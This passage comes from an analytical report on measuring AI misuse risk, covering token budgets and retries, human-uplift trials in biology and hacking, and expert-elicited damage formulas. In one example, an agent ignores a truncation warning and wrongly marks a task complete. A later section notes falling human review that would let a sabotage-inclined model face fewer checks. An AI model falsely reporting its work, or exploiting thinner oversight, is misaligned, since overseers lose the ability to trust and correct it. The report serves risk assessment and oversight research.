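Models also miss their own failures. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build an efficient way to process a large dataset. One agent opened a file too long to display in full, ignored a warning that the output had been cut short, and concluded that the job contained 49 items, when it actually contained millions. The agent delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped it.

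If the model in the ten-step example noticed only half its failures, it would complete each step 94.5% of the time, and the whole attack 57% of the time instead of 90%. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the scoring counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't have identified which one.

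Hackers can usually tell without extra effort whether an attempt worked. A novice following a model's chemistry instructions may not learn for days that a step went wrong, or why. Calculations of how much retries improve the odds of success are therefore a better guide to hacking than to chemical weapons.

The third assumption fails when somebody is defending the target. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and every failure carries a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. An attacker who plans up to five attempts then succeeds 46% of the time, compared with 83% if there were no defenders. If the chance of being shut out is 20%, the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. Results from AISI's undefended networks therefore include the full benefit of retrying without the risk of being shut out.

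Even without defenders, each attempt costs money. Irregular, which worked with AISI on token budgets, proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, that is about $33. Cost per success is high when the token budget for each run is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because the model keeps using tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success between those extremes is a better guide to what an attacker would pay than the cost at whatever limit the testers chose.

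### Many copies at once

An attacker can also split a computing budget among many copies of a model instead of using it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

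Splitting a token budget among copies of a model lowers performance most on tasks with many dependent steps. If ten copies shared 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", each would have 10 million, below the 30 million that a model needs to finish. Working separately, all ten would probably fail, while a single run with all the tokens could succeed. Copies that divided up the work and shared what they found might do much better, but tests of separate attempts can't show whether they would.

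Extending a single run eventually helps an agent less than making separate attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' solutions with Elo ratings, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to produce the best one, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Separate attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving as their budgets grew, but at the largest budgets all of them were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. Beyond that point, an attacker would do better to start again than to continue, provided that he could tell which result was best.

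No general rule gives the best way to split a computing budget among agents. In a theoretical analysis, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), the best split depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computing, and that rate varies with the model, the tools and the kind of task.

### Gains after training

A model's rating can become outdated even if nobody changes the model. In a 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they examined, such as tool use, better prompts and scaffolds, improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The models they studied are now obsolete, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from work done after initial training and from extra computation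 when the model is used.

Extra computing at the time of use can replace only part of a model's training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training computation tenfold needs about 25 times as much computing at the time of use to make up for it. Performance eventually levels off as this computing increases, and models with more training score higher at any given budget. A criminal group with a small open-weight model can narrow the gap to the best systems, but it can't close it just by paying for more tokens.

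External testers have found abilities that ordinary test settings miss. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber evaluations typically allow. With these larger budgets, the models solved some tasks that no model had solved before. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Elicitation can fall short in other ways, and testers can never be sure that they have tried everything. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend so much on the prompt and the examples chosen that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout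 and call their results a conservative lower bound.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that AI agents often look weak compared with people because testers give them a far smaller budget. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research papers, the best results from people with doctorates were about twice those of the best agent, but the people had four times as long. Agents at the time stopped improving after a few hours, so the shorter limit was reasonable in 2025, but it would be harder to defend for current models. METR (2026) notes that such comparisons need a common unit, such as dollars, for the resources each side uses.

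### What a rating should disclose

AISI gives a good example of how to report a capability result. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in AISI's setup with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. Anyone using this estimate in a risk assessment would also need to know the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, the scaffold and its memory, the tools and network access, and which safeguards were switched on.

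AISI asks all testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues also want them to state what feedback the model received, and to report scores over a range of budgets. If testers can run only one budget, the most useful thing to add is whether the score was still rising when the run stopped. A score that was still rising is only a lower bound, so it can't support a claim that the model is unable to do something.

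The number of attempts behind a success rate matters just as much. The invented System B had a 50% chance of producing a working attack on each attempt, and each misuser made five attempts. If testers had instead measured a 50% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, the chance per attempt would be only 13%, and the estimated yearly damage would be about $6.5 million. Using 50% as the chance per attempt would count the repeated attempts twice and raise the estimate to $25 million.

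## How working with people changes what a system can do

Nearly all the ratings so far measure a system working alone. In the damage estimate for System B, though, each attempt involves a person who picks a target, asks the model for help and acts on the answer. That person may supply something the model lacks, such as the ability to do physical work, or may misread good advice and do worse than the model would have done alone. Researchers have to test people and models together to find out which happens.

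### How a trial measures uplift

To measure uplift, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend giving the same tasks to people with ordinary tools, to the AI system alone, and to people who use the system. Two ratios then compare the results:

uplift = score of people with AI / score of people alone

synergy = score of people with AI / score of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher

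Suppose people alone solve 10% of the tasks, the system alone solves 40%, and people with the system solve 30%. A benchmark measures only the system's 40%. The uplift is 3, because people solve three times as many tasks with the system as without it, but the synergy is 0.75, because they solve only three quarters as many as the system does alone. They would do better if they passed on its answers unchanged.

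Uplift also helps separate the damage a system adds from damage that would happen anyway. If System B's users tried just as often with ordinary tools and produced half as many working attacks, the uplift would be 2, and $12.5 million of the $25 million in damage would occur even without the system.

The uplift ratio can mislead when reported without the underlying rates. An uplift of 2 can mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system gives people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, though, the lack of successes may be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 20 will contain no successes 36% of the time.

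Results also depend on whom the researchers recruit. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a trial in which freelance developers, rather than security experts, repair software flaws with AI help. These participants suit a study of developers without formal security training, but a security expert might gain much more or much less from the same model.

How much an AI appears to help also depends on the comparison group's resources. In one virology exercise in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), every participant received the published paper that explained the method. Novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it scored 58%. The published paper had probably supplied much of what the AI would otherwise have added.

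Finally, whoever runs a trial has to choose which outcome to measure. In an Anthropic trial that Vaccaro and colleagues list, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those who didn't. Someone with a better plan is still far from having a weapon. Such ratios also vary between trials of the same model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 in one trial of this kind and 1.5 in a later one.

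### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured performance on physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. An earlier laboratory trial by Anthropic, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), had only 8 participants.

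Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. They could search, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but they couldn't post questions, send messages or use AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Neither group received instructions for the tasks, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

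The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

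Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect.

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

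An uplift of 1.4 is consistent with the result for the full sequence, which rests on nine successes and has a wide interval, with 1.4 well inside it. The pooled estimate uses many more observations, including the results of people who completed one task and failed another. It is still weak evidence of a benefit, because its own interval includes 1 and Hong and colleagues added the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also found that a larger share of the AI group had reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Some of those people might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

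These models scored well on biology benchmarks but helped participants only a little, partly because they often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose. The AI group requested the right materials about as often as the internet group did. Another reason is that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Over the trial, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

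Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an uplift of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. Given Hong and colleagues' interval, an effect that large is unlikely for a typical task with those models. But a smaller uplift can matter if enough people have access. An uplift of 1.4 among 100,000 people who try adds ten times as many successes as an uplift of 5 among 1,000.

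The trial's result may not hold for newer models. GPT-5 became available to participants on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later systems may have better biological tools or easier interfaces. But the trial also gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

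### The same generation of models on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All the tasks were done on a computer, such as answering hard virology questions or writing code to design DNA fragments. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

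Models of about the same ability gave an uplift of about 3.5 on computer tasks and perhaps 1.4 in a laboratory. The participants and task difficulty also differed, so physical work may not explain the whole gap. But a benchmark score for o3 would be the same in both settings, so anyone using it to predict uplift would also have to consider what the user must do with the answer.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts who used only the internet. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%.

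The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, so the synergy was about 0.5. On a set of questions about human pathogens, the synergy was about 1, measured against the average model. Novices with AI clearly beat the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%, and some participants had found questions from that test online.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They connect this with earlier research, including Vaccaro and others (2024), showing that people can rely too little on a model that outperforms them. Checking a model's answers is generally sensible, but a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

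Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit an equation that predicts a model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers could then reserve slow human trials for spot checks. This seems worth trying, but the existing trials are too few and too inconsistent. The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by more than Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 (1.82) and Opus 4.5 (1.97) on a virus-reconstruction task. An equation fitted to written answers would also overpredict success in a laboratory.

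### Hacking with a partner

The evidence for cybersecurity is much thinner. Of the nine public trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one concerns hacking. Meta gave 62 of its staff a cybersecurity challenge, with and without AI, and found that AI had no significant effect. In a trial of that size, this result does not rule out a real benefit, especially from newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing directly whether the effect is small enough to be harmless, and designing trials with a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about.

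*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 of the 95 players in a live hacking contest. The model's reasoning was often good enough to solve the exercise, but players wrote poor prompts or left out information the model needed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) looked at a novice who used an AI security tool in similar exercises. The tool gave the novice a structure to follow and seemed to speed up progress, though one person's experience can't show how large the effect would be for others.

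In hacking, unlike laboratory work, the model can often do the whole job. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network with nobody advising it. A trial of people questioning a model in a chat window could therefore show little uplift, even if the model is dangerous when given a terminal and permission to act. To assess the risk of network intrusion, an assessor needs results both from trials with people and from tests of the model acting alone. The higher result is the better guide to what a determined criminal could do.

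### Experienced programmers

There is far better data on how AI affects people's work in programming. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

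METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger. Developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring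 a "material acceleration". An acceleration is plausible, but the trial gives hardly any idea of its size.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to double their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

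It is less certain how much of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 1.14 and 1.18 times, although they argue that these methods miss gains that grow with practice. Developers gained only about 12% when they started using the tools.

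People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, though the 12% could be due to chance. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools. METR's first trial used experienced developers on projects they knew well, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

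### Why faster coding yields less finished software

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by more than they increase the amount of useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, developers saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but issued only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions meant for users. More new apps appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four stores the study examined.

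They attribute the shrinking gain to stages that people still perform, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When AI does half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed, because the other half still takes as long as before.

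The same calculation applies to crime. Suppose a gang spends half its time writing exploits and the other half negotiating ransoms and moving money. A model that writes exploits ten times as fast lets the gang carry out 1.8 times as many attacks. If the next model also takes over most of the negotiating, so that AI does 95% of the work at the same tenfold speed, the gang can carry out 6.9 times as many. An exploit-writing benchmark would show no difference between the two models.

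The formula assumes that a job needs all its parts in fixed proportions. This seems nearly right for software, where Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At an elasticity of 0, extra AI output can't replace any human effort, and at higher values it can replace more.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the bottleneck is so strict in AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding once took half their time and nothing could replace the work they did in the other half, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore prefers a standard economic formula that allows some substitution. Under that formula, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root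 of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa also argues that an elasticity as low as 0.3 is implausible for this work, because it would mean that AI makes coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an even lower elasticity, 0.25, but for a different kind of work. The two estimates would be easier to reconcile if much of Anthropic's extra code had little value, a possibility Kwa takes seriously. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2, though he still thinks 2.5 is reasonable.

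Researchers who get 2.8 times as much done don't advance the field 2.8 times as fast, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula to convert the 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, although Anthropic has not published how it reached that conclusion.

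### What people add and where they get in the way

People add most when a task requires something the model can't do at all. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a person had to handle the cells. In an intrusion, a dishonest employee can give the model a password it would otherwise have to steal. People can also supply judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their research projects but chose weak experiments, and an experienced researcher might have stopped them on the first day.

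Expertise affects both sides of the uplift ratio. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a trained biologist might get more out of a model than the novices in their study did. The biologist would also succeed more often without it. The expert's uplift could therefore be smaller, even though the expert is far more dangerous than the novice when both have AI.

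When a model can complete a task on a computer, a user is more likely to worsen its results. But a user who recognises that the model is better can easily avoid this by using its answer unchanged. The model's score when working alone is therefore a better guide to what a practised misuser can achieve than the average result of a trial with beginners. In a laboratory, somebody still has to carry out the work, so the model's own score will usually overstate what its user can achieve.

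People also slow a system down by checking it, which is often desirable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though that measure would miss many security flaws.

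A similar change is visible in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop or use AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, although that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" (presumably because they run many agents at once), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A model inclined to sabotage research would face fewer human checks when working for these contributors than in early 2024, whatever its capability rating.

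## Estimating damage from a benchmark score

The damage estimates for Systems A and B came from multiplying invented numbers. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to replace such numbers with estimates that change with a benchmark score. It published a small pilot in March 2025 and a much larger report in December 2025, both on cybersecurity.

### The damage formula

The larger report has a simple formula at its core. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors to estimate a year's damage from one kind of attack:

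expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Most attacks take several steps, so the probability of success is itself a product, with one probability for each step.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 ransomware attacks a year. In each attempt, they have a 0.5 probability of getting into the victim's network, then a 0.4 probability of taking over an administrator's account, and then a 0.1 probability of encrypting the data before anybody stops them. An attempt therefore succeeds 2% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1), and 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes. At $200,000 per success, the damage is $4 million a year.

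If an AI model raises the probability of the last step from 0.1 to 0.3, the groups succeed 60 times and the damage is $12 million. If it instead raises the first step from 0.5 to 0.6, they succeed 24 times and the damage is $4.8 million. Even an equal rise matters more at the last step, where adding 0.1 doubles the damage, than at the first, where it increases the damage by a fifth. A model that got into every network could only double the damage, because the groups already get in half the time. An assessor therefore needs to know which step a benchmark tests and how often attackers already succeed at it.

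Small improvements at several steps also multiply into a large increase in damage, though a benchmark for any one step would show only a modest gain. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, all three probabilities and the damage per success by 30% each, the total damage would grow by a factor of 1.3⁶, or 4.8, to about $19 million.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability describes attackers who have already passed the earlier steps. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. In fact, 41% of attackers pass both steps, because most of those who reach the second step are skilled. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts how likely an attacker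 is to complete a step after completing the one before.

### Attacks without AI

Before estimating what AI adds, Murray and colleagues estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from it. They draw on crime statistics, past cases and reports from security companies, and a specialist reviews the result. They take the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics.

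One scenario is a ransomware attack on a small business by a gang of about ten people. Without AI, the gang succeeds at getting in 60% of the time, running its malicious code 50%, gaining higher privileges 70%, spreading to other machines 65% and carrying out the final encryption 80%. Multiplied together, these rates give the gang about an 11% chance of completing the attack, leaving aside some easier steps. Roughly 30% of victims then pay.

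These starting values limit how much AI can add. A model that made all five steps certain to succeed would increase the number of successful attacks about ninefold. It could raise the success rate of the final encryption step by a factor of only 1.25. The number of attackers and the number of attempts aren't limited in this way, so they allow much larger increases and much larger errors in the estimate.

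### From a solved task to a probability

SaferAI asks experts to estimate how often a criminal group would succeed with a model's help, because a benchmark score doesn't measure this. The pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single step of an attack on a large company, the creation and use of malware. The researchers told the experts that the group succeeds at this step 25% of the time without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, ranging from easy to hard. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

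The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of them because they had misread what was asked. Two others dropped out halfway, so the estimates for the harder puzzles come from only five people.

Those five experts had worked in two separate groups. For the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other group gave 33%. In the damage formula, the first group's average would multiply the yearly damage by 2.3 and the second group's by 1.3.

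The two groups had the same information about the puzzles and disagreed about what it meant. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group replied that a puzzle isolates one problem, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues call this distance between a test result and its practical meaning an "inference gap", and conclude that building more puzzles won't close it.

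The experts wrote down a first estimate, talked within their group for five minutes and then revised it. Discussion brought the two groups' averages closer together on the first three puzzles but moved them further apart on the fourth, from 52% and 33.5% to 58% and 33%. One expert raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. With so few people, the results may have depended as much on who was in each group as on the puzzle.

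A harder puzzle also isn't always more useful. One expert gave the group a 45% chance with a model that could solve a 42-minute puzzle, but 40% with one that could solve a 123-minute puzzle, because the longer puzzle seemed tedious and less relevant to malware. Some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### Combining the estimates

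For the December report, nine cybersecurity experts estimated all ten factors in the small-business ransomware scenario. Each factor had five benchmark tasks, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Some factors depended on Cybench and others on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

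Murray and colleagues combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to estimate a year's damage. Repeating this many times gives the average damage and the spread of the estimates. Using the same expert for every value in a draw matters because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack.

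A few high estimates can raise the average far above what most experts expect. If eight experts expect $5 million in damage and the ninth expects $200 million, the average is about $27 million. Similarly, the report's average based on the human experts was higher than the middle half of the simulated results.

Researchers still have to convert a real model's benchmark score into the hardest task it can solve, but models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 had found five of the 47 flaws in BountyBench, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upward until the next one would have taken the total past 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of those and three much harder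 ones. This conversion could make the agent look more or less useful to a criminal than it is, depending on which flaws matter in an attack.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

The nine scenarios range from e-mail fraud by an amateur to spying by a state. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst or one of three other specialists. The table compares the simulated experts' estimates for attackers using the AI of October 2025 with those for attackers without useful AI.

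| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | E-mail fraud that redirects invoice payments | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's services with traffic | Higher |
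| Crime group of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small business | Higher |
| Crime group of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a much larger power company | Higher |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

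Risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was significantly higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The best models of October 2026 are probably closer to that hypothetical model than to the best models of a year earlier, so the October 2025 estimates are probably out of date. The method also stops working once the benchmarks saturate.

Murray and colleagues divide an increase in damage among the factors multiplied to estimate it by comparing the logarithms of each factor's proportional change. In the example with 100 groups, if AI raised the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6 at the first step and from 0.1 to 0.3 at the last, the damage would reach $14.4 million. The last step would account for 86% of the increase and the first for 14%. Across the nine scenarios, the largest contribution came variously from the number of attackers,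 the probability of success and the damage per attack, but never from the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts expected criminals to limit their attempts because they feared the police and lacked servers and other infrastructure.

A hacking score bears most directly on the probability that an attack succeeds. Damage is harder to predict from the score because, in some scenarios, most of the estimated change in damage came from factors that depend on what criminals choose to do.

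The largest increase is for e-mail fraud, which has the weakest connection to the benchmarks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts justified their estimates by noting that models can write personalized e-mails and gather information about targets. That is true, but the earlier figures on phishing complaints suggest that writing the e-mail may not be what limits this crime.

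### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues could compare human experts with simulated ones only on ransomware attacks against small businesses. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

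Much of that gap arises because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were each half as large as the other side's, their total would be an eighth as large, even if both sides agreed on every probability. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described one of the simulated experts as conservative about attackers' abilities.

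The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, and several started at 60% or higher, which left little room for disagreement. A language model may also have been trained on the same articles and reports that human experts read, so both could make the same errors and still agree.

The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the simulated ones. One specialist checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, but this check would probably miss a consistent tendency to guess low. If the pattern from the ransomware scenario holds in the other scenarios, their estimated increases are too small.

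### Why risk appeared to fall

Estimated risk fell for ransomware against large companies and for the theft of weapons designs. This is surprising, since criminals or spies could simply not use a new tool that made them less dangerous. Murray and colleagues suggest two causes, which they think acted together.

One explanation is that the simulated experts expected AI to hinder a top state unit. A model can mislead its users or waste their time, and such a unit has little to gain from a tool weaker than its own staff. AI could hinder skilled people for a while, as it apparently did the experienced programmers METR studied in early 2025. But the simulated experts acknowledged that a top state unit would probably be skilled enough to limit such problems.

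The other explanation concerns the ranges that the simulated experts gave. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average depends on its limits as well as on the most likely value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that, without AI, the most likely damage per success is $200,000, but it could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $2 million. The average is $475,000. A simulated expert then considers an AI model and decides that it makes no difference. The expert repeats the most likely value of $200,000 but gives a range of only $100,000 to $300,000. The average falls by 58%, to $200,000, only because the range changed.

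The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the ones they started from, so part of the apparent fall comes from the method. The same fault probably lowered the estimates in some of the seven scenarios where risk rose, because it affected individual factors there too. An easy check would be to ask the simulated experts about an AI model that gives no help. If their answers don't reproduce the starting estimate, the difference measures the error.

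### What the estimates can support

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They call the results illustrative but say the numbers may still help with relative questions, such as which defences to fund first. That seems reasonable within a single scenario, where the same experts judged every step. Comparisons between scenarios are harder to justify, because the error from narrow ranges was larger in some scenarios than in others.

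The estimates also assume that every attacker has full access to the model's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for how often attackers get past the safeguards. This factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds, because attackers without access can still attack without AI. In the example where AI raises damage from $4 million to $12 million, if only a quarter of attackers get access, the damage is $6 million, which is the original $4 million plus a quarter of the added $8 million. Applying the factor to the full $12 million would incorrectly give $3 million.

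The method doesn't fit entirely new attacks well, because it multiplies the current number of attackers by the uplift. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the result is zero for any uplift, and somebody would have to guess the number of new attackers directly. The method also produces an average, which can hide a small chance of enormous damage. A government would probably want to treat steady losses of $10 million a year differently from a 1% annual chance of losing $1 billion, though both average $10 million a year.

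### Checking the experts against events

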